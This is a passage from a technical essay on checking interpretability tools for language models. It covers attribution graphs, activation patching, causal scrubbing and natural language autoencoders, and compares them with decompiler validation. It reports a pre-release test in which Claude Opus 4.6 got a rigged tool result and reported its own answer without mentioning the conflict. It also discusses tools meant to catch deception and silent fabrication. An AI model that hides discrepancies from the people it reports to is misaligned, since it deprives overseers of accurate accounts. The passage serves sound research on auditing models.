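A second example shows that graphs can look alike when the computations differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the decision got strong input from features on the word "banana", and the small differences in that input didn't explain the different answers. But one set of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did when it clashed. An edge in an ordinary attribution graph adds up the contributions of all the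 heads, so the graph doesn't show this difference.

Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the prompt, but found no clear evidence that it did. When they replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' comparison, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Frozen attention can also make a real cause look irrelevant. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. If a researcher suppressed the features that mark Sally as an aunt but kept attention frozen, the heads would still attend to "Sally" and copy the name, so the features would seem unimportant. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the heads' comparison and let attention respond, the model stopped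 copying and predicted generic names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues' version of the extended method explains the activations between layers instead of imitating the MLP layers, so its edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

Inactive features cause a similar gap. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are on by default for questions, until a familiar name switches them off. Suppose the model recognises a name and invents an answer about the person. The graph shows which active features promoted that answer, and suppressing them probably makes the answer less likely. But the model would normally have declined to answer, so the researcher also needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. A successful test of the active features doesn't check this, so it can make a partial explanation look complete.

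Researchers can also miss an intervention's effect on an inactive feature. If a feature's threshold is 1, an intervention could raise its input from −20 to 0.9, almost enough to activate it, and the researcher would record no change because the activation is zero at both values. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing a single other feature would activate them.

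### Compensation inside the original

When a researcher removes something a model uses, other parts of the model may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of a model's attention heads to stop it from copying "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

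*Many Are My Names* describes the same difficulty with features at different tokens. The model attends to the same information at more than one token, and each token has its own features, so a behaviour that the researchers remove at one token comes back through features at another. The effect of removing a feature therefore understates its role.

When either of two features is enough to produce an output, removing just one leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who tests features one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the output.

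Models probably often use several parallel paths to produce an output. Lindsey and colleagues found this on almost every prompt they investigated. For example, features for Michael Jordan support the output "basketball", and so does a more general path that promotes the names of sports. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can be important even if the output doesn't strictly depend on it.

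When other parts of a model compensate for an intervention, a wrong negative claim, such as "this feature plays no part", can pass the test. Positive claims also become harder to refute, because a small effect could mean either that the feature is unimportant or that something else took over. Researchers usually respond to the second possibility by intervening more strongly, changing more components at once or freezing more of the model. Each of these can reveal a real cause that compensation was hiding, but a stronger intervention can also give an irrelevant feature an effect. Freezing also changes what the result means, because the frozen parts can't react to the intervention as they could in ordinary use.

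### Whether the test is independent of the explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026) give a more general account of these problems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique of a different tool. In that tool, one network describes a model's activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. They argue that an accurate rebuild shows only that the description picks out the right activation.

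One example is a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If the second were replaced with a false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the statement was true.

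They therefore propose that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it, and that the training that produced the explanation must not have been able to adapt to the test. They also score an explanation in proportion to how many of its predictions about altered states are correct.

By this standard, checking the direct effects in an attribution graph is not a test, because no result could have contradicted the graph. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise a model's weights. Such methods explain nothing about the model. Checking direct effects has much the same fault, because the calculation does not depend on the original model's MLP weights.

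Šekrst and Geld regard the Dallas intervention as the best available standard, but the test isn't fully independent of the explanation because the features that the researchers changed belong to the transcoder. However, the researchers read the answer, "Sacramento", from the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to imply effects that then failed to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that this check reduces the problem without removing it.

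An intervention test would refute many wrong explanations, but not one that skips an intermediate step or treats separate computations as a single unit. The claim that the test would have refuted the explanation if it had been incorrect is therefore too strong.

An intervention can also fail to show which label is correct. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers edited a description of an activation, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized". They then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions, and its outputs changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the model's choice, but note that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. Steering would have an effect in the same direction in all three cases.

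One defense of interventions is that the transcoder has limited freedom to be wrong. Olah notes that each step of a transcoder has to reproduce the original model's true activations after a single nonlinear operation. He compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to match their memory after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because one feature can supply the output of several layers and so skip a step.

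A specific predicted change is hard to get by accident. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering two models with a random feature brought their refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Steering with the feature that the researchers had identified for refusal gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. A random feature can therefore pass the test if a researcher predicts only that refusals will fall, so predicting a rise is much more informative.

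In the capital-city swaps, Birardi and Paulo's labelled features were roughly 100 times as likely as random ones to produce the intended capital.

That ratio is evidence against a chance result, but not against a rival explanation that implies the same answer. In the Dallas graph, for example, the "Texas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" features. Swapping Texas for California should give "Sacramento" whichever route contributes more. To find out which does, a researcher would have to block one route and repeat the swap.

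## Tests that do not rely on the replacement model

The interventions described so far all changed transcoder features. A researcher can also test a claim such as "the model reaches Austin by way of Texas" using only the original model's prompt and internal states. A faulty feature can't affect the result of such a test, but it can still lead the researcher to test the wrong claim.

### Editing the prompt

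Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and getting "Sacramento" does little to test whether the model finds the state first and then its capital, because a model that had memorised the city and capital as a pair would give the same answer. An edit is useful if the two kinds of model would answer differently.

For example, the researcher could begin the prompt with an invented fact, such as "In this story, the capital of Texas is Lubbock." A model that finds the state and then looks up its capital should answer "Lubbock" to the Dallas question, while a model that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" should still answer "Austin". The model might also answer "Austin" because it ignored the invented fact, so the researcher should separately ask for the capital of Texas. If the model answers "Lubbock" to that question but "Austin" to the one about Dallas, the Texas step is probably not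 producing the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both routes, so the probabilities of "Lubbock" and "Austin" would be more informative than the top answer.

The answer "Lubbock" would be weaker evidence for the claim than "Austin" would be against it, because the invented sentence mentions Texas, which might lead the model to use a route it seldom uses on the ordinary prompt.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" to test whether that word was the trigger. The model still answered in Russian, which ruled out "vodka" but didn't identify the real trigger. The researchers then searched the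 training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English and paired with untranslated responses.

### Copying a state from another run

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. To test the Dallas claim, the researcher runs the model on the Oakland prompt and records the residual stream at one layer and token position. The researcher then runs the Dallas prompt, replaces the vector at the same place with the recorded one, and lets the model finish. If that place encodes which US state the city is in, the answer should change to "Sacramento". If the answer stays "Austin" after patching each place where the graph has Texas features, either the claim is wrong or the model also holds the information somewhere else.

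Patching copies values that the model computes on a real prompt, whereas no prompt gives a transcoder feature −4 times its usual activation. Several earlier studies prefer patching for this reason, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models.

A copied vector contains everything the model has stored at that place, which may include the city, the state, the question and even the finished answer. The question is the same in both prompts, but copying any of the other three would produce "Sacramento". Patching a whole vector therefore shows where the relevant information is but not whether it is "California".

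Patching connections one at a time can also misrepresent a mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit, then scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Patching each connection scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings, while several faster approximations of patching scored between 0.71 and 0.81. They had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that the effect of changing one connection may not reliably predict the effect of changing several together.

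### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention can copy just the part of a vector that the researcher believes holds one variable, such as the state. The researcher then checks whether the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap.

The choice of source prompt matters a lot. Suppose the source is "Fact: the largest city in the state containing Oakland is", which the model should complete with "Los Angeles". Most of the things that the copied part could hold now lead to different answers to the Dallas question:

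| What the copied part holds | Answer to the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| The state, California | Sacramento |
| The finished answer, Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| The question, "largest city" | Houston |
| Nothing the model uses here | Austin |

Any answer except "Sacramento" would refute the claim that this part holds the state. But "Sacramento" would also appear if the part held the city, Oakland, so the researcher needs another source prompt that identifies California without naming one of its cities, such as "Fact: the largest city in the Golden State is".

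The formal condition comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program $H$. Here, $H$ finds the state $S$ from the city and then answers the question about $S$. Let $N$ be the network, $\Pi$ the part of its internal state that supposedly holds $S$, $b$ the prompt that the model has to complete and $c$ the source prompt. The condition is

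$$N_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)=H_{S\leftarrow S(c)}(b)$$

The test compares the network's answer to prompt $b$ when $\Pi$ is set to the value it takes on prompt $c$ with the program's answer to $b$ when $S$ is set to the value it takes on $c$. If the hypothesis is exactly right, the two answers are equal for every pair of prompts. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs for which they match, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

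To find $\Pi$, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS). It trains a set of directions in the network's internal state until swapping values along them changes the answers as $H$ predicts. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was generally the best method for locating variables on their benchmark.

One of the benchmark's tasks is close to the Dallas claim. Researchers swap the country that a model associates with a city, then ask for the city's country, continent or language. Half the prompts ask about the country and should get a new answer, while the other half should not change, so a swap that did nothing would give the expected answer on about half the pairs. DAS scored 67% at the best layer of Gemma 2 and 61% at the best layer of Llama 3.1, which is weak support for a separate "country" variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoder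 features, scored no higher than 56%. Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual entries of the model's vectors.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. For 17 + 25, they copied in the supposed carry from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the copied part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Results were at chance for Gemma 2 and only slightly better for Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't find. The two main pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 don't include a separate carry step either.

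### Causal scrubbing

A model could pass the interchange test for "Texas" and still get most of its confidence in "Austin" from elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method for testing a complete hypothesis by replacing every internal value that, according to the hypothesis, could change without affecting the behaviour.

For the Dallas claim, suppose the hypothesis is that the answer depends only on the state and on the request for a capital, and that the state depends only on the city. When the model completes the Dallas prompt, the software makes these replacements:

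- It takes the "state" value from a run on a prompt about another Texan city, such as Houston.
- It takes the "capital" value from a run on any other prompt that asks for a capital.
- It takes every remaining component's output from a run on a random prompt.

If the hypothesis is complete, the model should still answer "Austin" with about the same confidence. Any shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" now carries information about a random prompt, so confidence will fall if the shortcut matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 both have such shortcuts and would probably lose some confidence. That drop would refute the claim that the Texas step is the whole explanation, but not the claim that the step exists.

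Redwood Research replaces a component's value with one from a random prompt instead of setting it to zero because the component may affect how the model works even if it carries no information about the task. For example, later layers may depend on the value's typical size. Using a value from another prompt keeps it in the usual range and removes only its connection to the current prompt.

The method has exposed gaps in explanations that seemed plausible. For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, a broad hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance, and a more detailed version recovered 72%. In another small model, the standard account of "induction", in which the model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding further paths to the hypothesis.

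A wrong hypothesis can score highly because causal scrubbing can't separate two variables that always vary together in the test prompts. If every prompt asks for a capital, "the state is Texas" and "the answer is Austin" are true of exactly the same prompts. A two-step hypothesis would then score well even if the model went straight from the city to its answer, and the researcher would need prompts with other questions to tell the two apart. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out a component that normally suppresses the behaviour.

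Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in a comment on the post that these results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. He suspected that one reason few others used the method was that it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on very small models and had largely confirmed an existing account of how one such model does modular arithmetic.

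### How much the score depends on the method

Researchers often summarise tests like these with a faithfulness score, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains after they remove everything outside the claimed mechanism. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small differences in the removal method can change the score a lot. They list six choices, including what value replaces the removed part and whether to remove whole components or single connections. Seven well-known studies had each made a different combination of these choices.

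The Dallas prompt shows why the choice of prompts to average over can matter. Suppose a component signals that the question asks for a capital. If a researcher replaces its output with its average over many prompts that ask for capitals, the average still contains the signal, and the component looks unimportant. If the average covers all sorts of questions, the signal disappears and the component looks essential. Both results are correct, but the two tests measure different things about the model.

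Automated methods for finding mechanisms have the same problem. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two methods that estimate how much each component matters without patching every one, using six tasks and five models. For the same task, the two methods' sets of important components had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. One of the methods gave sets with an overlap of 0.56 for two different tasks, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did.

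They also removed each task's components and measured how much accuracy fell. With one method, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. If removing a component stops the model from answering "Austin", that is therefore weak evidence that the component has anything to do with Texas, unless the model can still do unrelated tasks.

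*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports some improvements from a community contest built on the MIB benchmark. One team noticed that some connections seem to help with a task in one sample of prompts and hurt in another. The team dropped these unstable connections and made other changes to how it selected connections, and its results were close to or better than those of the best existing methods on most tasks. But for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the distance between the simplified model and the original was 0.45, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for three standard methods. Averaging the scores from several methods also worked well.

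### Right answers by the wrong route

Even patching in activations from a real run can put the network into an unusual state, because the rest of the run still comes from the other prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce such states. The unusual state may be harmless, or it may activate a dormant part of the network that produces the expected answer, as in the small network that copies its input.

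In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them by pushing later layers outside their usual range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

DAS was good at finding these pathways. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king". When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on this task got most of their effect from the pathways. DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answers, whether or not the model normally uses it.

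Checking whether the patched state looks normal didn't help. In the pronoun task, interventions that depended on hidden pathways were, if anything, closer to ordinary states than genuine interventions were. Liu and Chen had more success limiting each neuron in the later layers to the range it covers in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test worked when individual neurons had left their usual range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

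A researcher who gets "Sacramento" from an interchange intervention can also check whether the answer holds when the later neurons' activations are kept within the range they cover on real prompts about California. If the answer reverts to "Austin", the intervention is not evidence about how the model normally works.

The problem seems uncommon in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. But when Liu and Chen tested subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B and barred DAS from the directions the model mainly uses, about 30% of successful interventions relied on such neurons. Their check misses pathways that stay within the normal range, so both figures could be too low.

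### A second instrument

Researchers can also compare an attribution graph with the output of a different interpretability tool, such as the natural language autoencoder that Šekrst and Geld criticise. Both of its networks are adapted from copies of the model it describes. The verbalizer takes an activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it, and the reconstructor turns these back into a vector. Researchers measure how close the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ is to the original $h$ with

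$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect rebuild, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers used an autoencoder that describes a model's internal activity in words to study Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that stored answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote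 the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

They then built an attribution graph for the same answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, before the tool had run. When the model wrote its answer, it used both the stored result and the tool's result, but relied more on the stored one.

The two methods work differently, so a mistake specific to one is unlikely to appear in the other. The graph could also have contradicted the descriptions, for example by showing no trace of 491 until after the tool returned its result. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the model computed 491 while reading the problem. It is weaker evidence that the model ignored the tool because it had a stored answer, since neither method changed anything in the original model to see whether its answer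 would change.

### Why two instruments can make the same mistake

Both tools favour explanations that sound plausible in context. Before its main training, the verbalizer is trained on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A false story that fits the transcript well could influence both the verbalizer's description and the labels researchers choose for the features. Researchers who have read the descriptions may also look for the same story in the graph.

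Two tools are more likely to be wrong together if their errors share a cause. If each tool gives a wrong account in 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and they will rarely be wrong in the same way. If half of each tool's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong in about 11% of cases, and in most of those they will probably give the same wrong account.

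The training also does little to correct false details in the descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the quality of the rebuilt vector could separate true accounts of an activation from false ones. The true account gave a better rebuilt vector than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it did better than fluent versions with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. This supports the objection that Šekrst and Geld raise.

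Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and that further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. So if a description and a graph agree on a broad theme, that isn't a reason to trust the details.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse trend in three families of open models, where the standard training made descriptions more useful but also added more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a model had silently made something up, which is close to the kind of behaviour auditors want to catch. Scores on all their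 tests improved early in training, but long training could lower some of them.

Researchers can also use an autoencoder to intervene in the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's state after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two descriptions, as in the experiment on even numbers. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the state with the vector rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. This replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme.

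Activation patching could test the explanation for the rigged tool without either instrument. The researcher would run the model on a similar problem whose answer is 387 and copy the model's states from that run onto the tokens of the original problem, with the tool still returning 492. If the model relies on what it computed while reading the problem, it should report 387. An answer of 492 would count against the explanation, because the model would be using the tool's result. A model that recalculated the sum just before answering would also report 387, so the researcher would have to repeat the patch at later layers, where the finished answer is present but the numbers in the problem no longer affect the result.

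## Following a reconstruction error through each workflow

A mistake in pseudo-code or an attribution graph does harm only if it reaches the conclusion. Four kinds of mistake occur in both: a wrong type or label, a step that isn't in the original program or model, a missing step, and a false claim that something never happens. The same kind of mistake can be easy to keep out of the conclusion when working with one and hard when working with the other.

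### A wrong type or a wrong label

The decompiler marked the signed length in the invented `copy_name` function as unsigned. Researchers labelled a Claude 3.5 Haiku feature for adding a 6 to a 9 as "the sum ends in 5". Both descriptions fit most of the cases anyone would look at first.

The analyst can correct the type by reading one instruction, because `jg` shows both that the pseudo-code is wrong and what the type should be. The researcher has no equivalent instruction to read. Finding that the feature is inactive on a sum such as 37 + 58 rules out the label but doesn't supply a better one.

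Researchers often test a label automatically by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something merely correlated with it. A feature can also miss cases that its label covers. Ameisen and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a very specific feature takes over cases from a general one and leaves something like a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The label "U.S. cities" would look right on every text where that feature is active, and the error would show only on a prompt about New York or Los Angeles.

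An intervention doesn't help much here. Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature on 36 + 59 makes 95 less likely whichever label is right.

A wrong width or sign can also suggest a flaw that the program doesn't have. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) describes a function that rejects any request reaching past the end of a buffer. The decompiled version adds the offset and the length as 32-bit numbers and compares the sum with the buffer's size. On some inputs the sum wraps round to 0, so the decompiled version accepts a request that the original rejects, even though the two matched on every supplied test, including the boundary cases. An analyst who trusted the decompiled version would suspect a vulnerability, then fail to trigger it in the real program.

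### A step that the original doesn't have

Language models that repair pseudo-code can add code of their own. Zhou and colleagues report that attempts to regenerate missing code this way often introduce semantic errors. Suppose the model adds a check for lengths over 64 to a function that has none. The analyst can confirm that the check isn't in the original program by finding no comparison and jump before the `call memcpy`, or by running the program with a length of 65 and seeing that it copies the data. Finding the right instructions may be harder, because code that a model has rewritten may have lost the decompiler's links to them.

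Olah's absolute-value transcoder also has a step that the original model lacks, a single feature for a recurring list. Subtracting the whole feature doesn't reveal the mistake, but changing one number in the list and comparing the transcoder's response with the original model's does.

Olah built this comparison into the training. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, but the invented feature links three of them. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the feature. The full table would take a lot of computation, so Olah nudged the input in random directions and compared the two responses.

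A researcher could use the same nudges to check a finished transcoder, but would have to tolerate some mismatch. Olah expects neurons that serve several concepts to blur a real model's Jacobian in ways that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

### A missing step

When a decompiler loses an entry from a jump table, the analyst can look in the disassembly for instructions that no line of pseudo-code covers. If the disassembler missed them too, the analyst has to run the program. A trace containing an address outside the disassembly proves that code is missing and shows where it is.

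Some decompilers collect this evidence themselves. Abusabha and Hwang describe an early system by Cifuentes and colleagues that ran the program and watched its behaviour, which helped with calculated jumps and data mixed into the code.

No method finds every missing step, because working out exactly which instructions a program can reach is undecidable. No algorithm gets it right for all programs. *DeCompCert*, the decompiler with a machine-checked proof, avoids this problem by starting from the compiler's assembly text.

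An error node marks a gap in an attribution graph, much as a warning in pseudo-code marks a jump that the decompiler couldn't follow. But if the model goes from A to C through a step B and the transcoder skips B, the graph doesn't mark the omission. Removing A still gives the predicted result, and the researcher can't remove B because the transcoder has no feature for it.

One way to look for B is to build a second graph with per-layer transcoders, whose features can't contribute to later layers directly. Another is to copy states from a different run into the layers between A and C.

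Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues propose a stricter rule in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025). They divide a network into a sequence of components and require the explanation to have a matching step for each one, so an explanation that goes from A to C must also account for the components in between. For each step, they test whether it computes the same thing as its component, and whether the network still gives the same answer when the step replaces the component. They then repeat both tests on the whole chain from the input up to that step.

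The tests on the whole chain matter because small errors add up. If each step is wrong on 5% of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong on as many as 50%. Twenty steps could be wrong on every input, so the separate results guarantee nothing about the accuracy of a chain that long.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the rule to two small transformers, one trained on modular arithmetic and one that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses has a solution. Each explanation covered the model's entire task. An attribution graph couldn't meet this standard because it covers only one prompt and doesn't explain where attention goes.

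### A claim that something never happens

One counterexample refutes a claim of this kind in either field, but analysts have better tools than researchers for confirming one.

Hu and colleagues use symbolic execution, which treats a function's inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions under which each path through the code runs. A solver then searches for an input on which the original and decompiled versions give different outputs. If the search finishes without finding one, the two versions agree on every input within the modelled limits, such as buffers of a fixed size. Their system, SymDec, reports an unfinished search as a partial result. In more than half of 960 decompilation tasks, made from 120 functions, it produced a version that passed the tests and showed no difference from the original in a complete search.

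*DeCompCert* provides a stronger guarantee for the programs it accepts. If the reconstructed C is safe, meaning that it never does anything C leaves undefined, the theorem guarantees that it has the same observable behaviour as the assembly. An analyst could therefore prove from the C that the program never opens a particular file, and the proof would also hold for the assembly.

Researchers have nothing comparable for a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A report that a feature plays no part in refusals could be wrong because the feature is inactive on the prompts tested but decisive on others, or because the rest of the model compensates when the feature is removed. Removing it on many varied prompts gives a statistical limit for similar prompts, as repeated runs do for a program.

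| Error in the reconstruction | Check that catches it in a program | How it gets through | Check that catches it in a network | How it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or label | Reading the instructions that use the value | The code looks normal, so nobody opens the disassembly | A prompt on which two candidate labels imply different activity | Nobody thinks of the rival label |
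| Invented step | Looking for its instructions, or running an input that the step would affect | The tests include no such input | Changing part of the input and comparing the responses | The researcher removes the whole unit at once |
| Missing step | Looking for instructions with no line of pseudo-code, or addresses in a trace with no listing | The tools missed the code and no run reaches it | A second transcoder of a different design, or states copied from another run | The test uses the same features and frozen attention as the graph |
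| "It never happens" | One run refutes it; a solver or a proof can confirm it for some code | A rare trigger, or behaviour outside the solver's limits | One prompt refutes it | Untested prompts, inactive features and compensation |

### What there is to compare a claim with

Programs do better in the table mainly because each line of pseudo-code corresponds to instructions whose meaning the processor's designer publishes. Two analysts who disagree about `jg` can look up its definition, but they can't settle the disagreement with another decompiler's output. Asjad makes the same point about research, where Ghidra's output can't serve as the correct answer because it has known errors.

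The comparison can sometimes cover a whole program. Abusabha and Hwang describe Decompetition, a system in which people rewrite the source until it compiles to the same bytes as the original, so they know exactly when they have finished.

No manual defines what a feature means, so researchers measure how well the features reproduce the MLP outputs. This is a poor guide to whether they are the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an example from a test network whose true vectors were known. The transcoder reproduced the outputs with a normalised error of only 0.01, but the vectors that its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

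The contrast has exceptions. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A researcher could compare such a feature with the neuron itself, although nobody has written down what the neuron means either.

Reliable labels wouldn't remove all the difficulty. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied a network modelled on a fruit fly's visual system, with connections that follow the real brain's wiring. Each unit stands for a known type of cell, so nobody has to guess its label. The network's developers had trained 50 copies to detect motion. Dhawan searched each copy for a small group of cell types that could reproduce the responses of its main motion-sensing cells, and succeeded in 25. Dhawan then checked whether six of the successful groups also produced responses of the right strength, and only two did. An explanation that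 fits one trained copy may be wrong about another with identical wiring.

### Exact values and sizes of effect

An analyst who stops `copy_name` at the `call` reads one exact number from `rdx`. A researcher can read a network's activations just as exactly, but has to compare them with a predicted effect size, which they never match perfectly. In the invented chain of A, B and C, C falls by 0.3, which confirms a prediction that it will fall but refutes a prediction that it will fall by at least 1.

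The size also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the removed value. Dhawan replaced the signal in each of the fly network's 604 types of connection, one type at a time, with an average, and compared the measured effects with a fast estimate. The estimate's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects when it assumed the same replacement, but only 0.126 when it assumed that the signal dropped to zero. Both versions picked out the most important connections well, scoring 0.970 and 0.933 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A researcher who looked only at those scores would have missed how badly the second estimate ranked the effects.

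Palumbo and colleagues make network checks more like program checks by translating internal states into discrete values. The researcher can then count the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. With 10 disagreements in 200 inputs, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. The explanation must still be precise enough to specify a value for every input, and the label "say a capital" is not.

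### What a passed check is worth

Suppose that 70% of the claims people draw from a reconstruction are right, and that a check passes 95% of the right ones. How strongly a pass supports a claim then depends mostly on what fraction of wrong claims also pass. The table follows 1,000 claims through two checks, one that passes 5% of wrong claims and one that passes 60% because it shares errors with the reconstruction.

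| | Check passes 5% of wrong claims | Check passes 60% of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims that pass (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong claims that pass (of 300) | 15 | 180 |
| All claims that pass | 680 | 845 |
| Share of passed claims that are right | 98% | 79% |

Before any check, a claim had a 70% chance of being right, so the check with shared errors adds only nine percentage points. Even if it passed all 700 right claims, the share of passed claims that are right would rise only from 79% to 80%.

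A second check helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose it passes 95% of the right claims and 5% of the wrong ones among the 845, regardless of the first check's results. About 632 right claims and 9 wrong ones remain, so nearly 99% are right. If the second check instead passes the same 180 wrong claims as the first, the share stays at about 79%. Used alone, a check that passes every claim, as a test of an arrow's direct effect nearly does, leaves the chance that a claim is right at 70%.

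These percentages are invented, but Hu and colleagues measured something close for programs. They took decompiled functions that had passed all ten supplied tests and searched for further differences from the original. They confirmed a difference in 4.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% when they used random inputs. The comparable figures in the invented example are the 2% and 21% of passed claims that are wrong. The true share for these functions could be higher than 4.5%, because some searches didn't finish. A language model had also repaired the functions using the test results, so the 4.5% figure is only weak evidence of how often an analyst misreads ordinary pseudo-code.

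A similar measurement for attribution graphs would need a set of claims already known to be wrong. Researchers could create these claims from small networks whose workings are known, or by deliberately altering correct graphs, and then count how many pass a standard intervention test.

### A procedure for both fields

The same four steps suit an analyst with a debugger and a researcher with an attribution graph.

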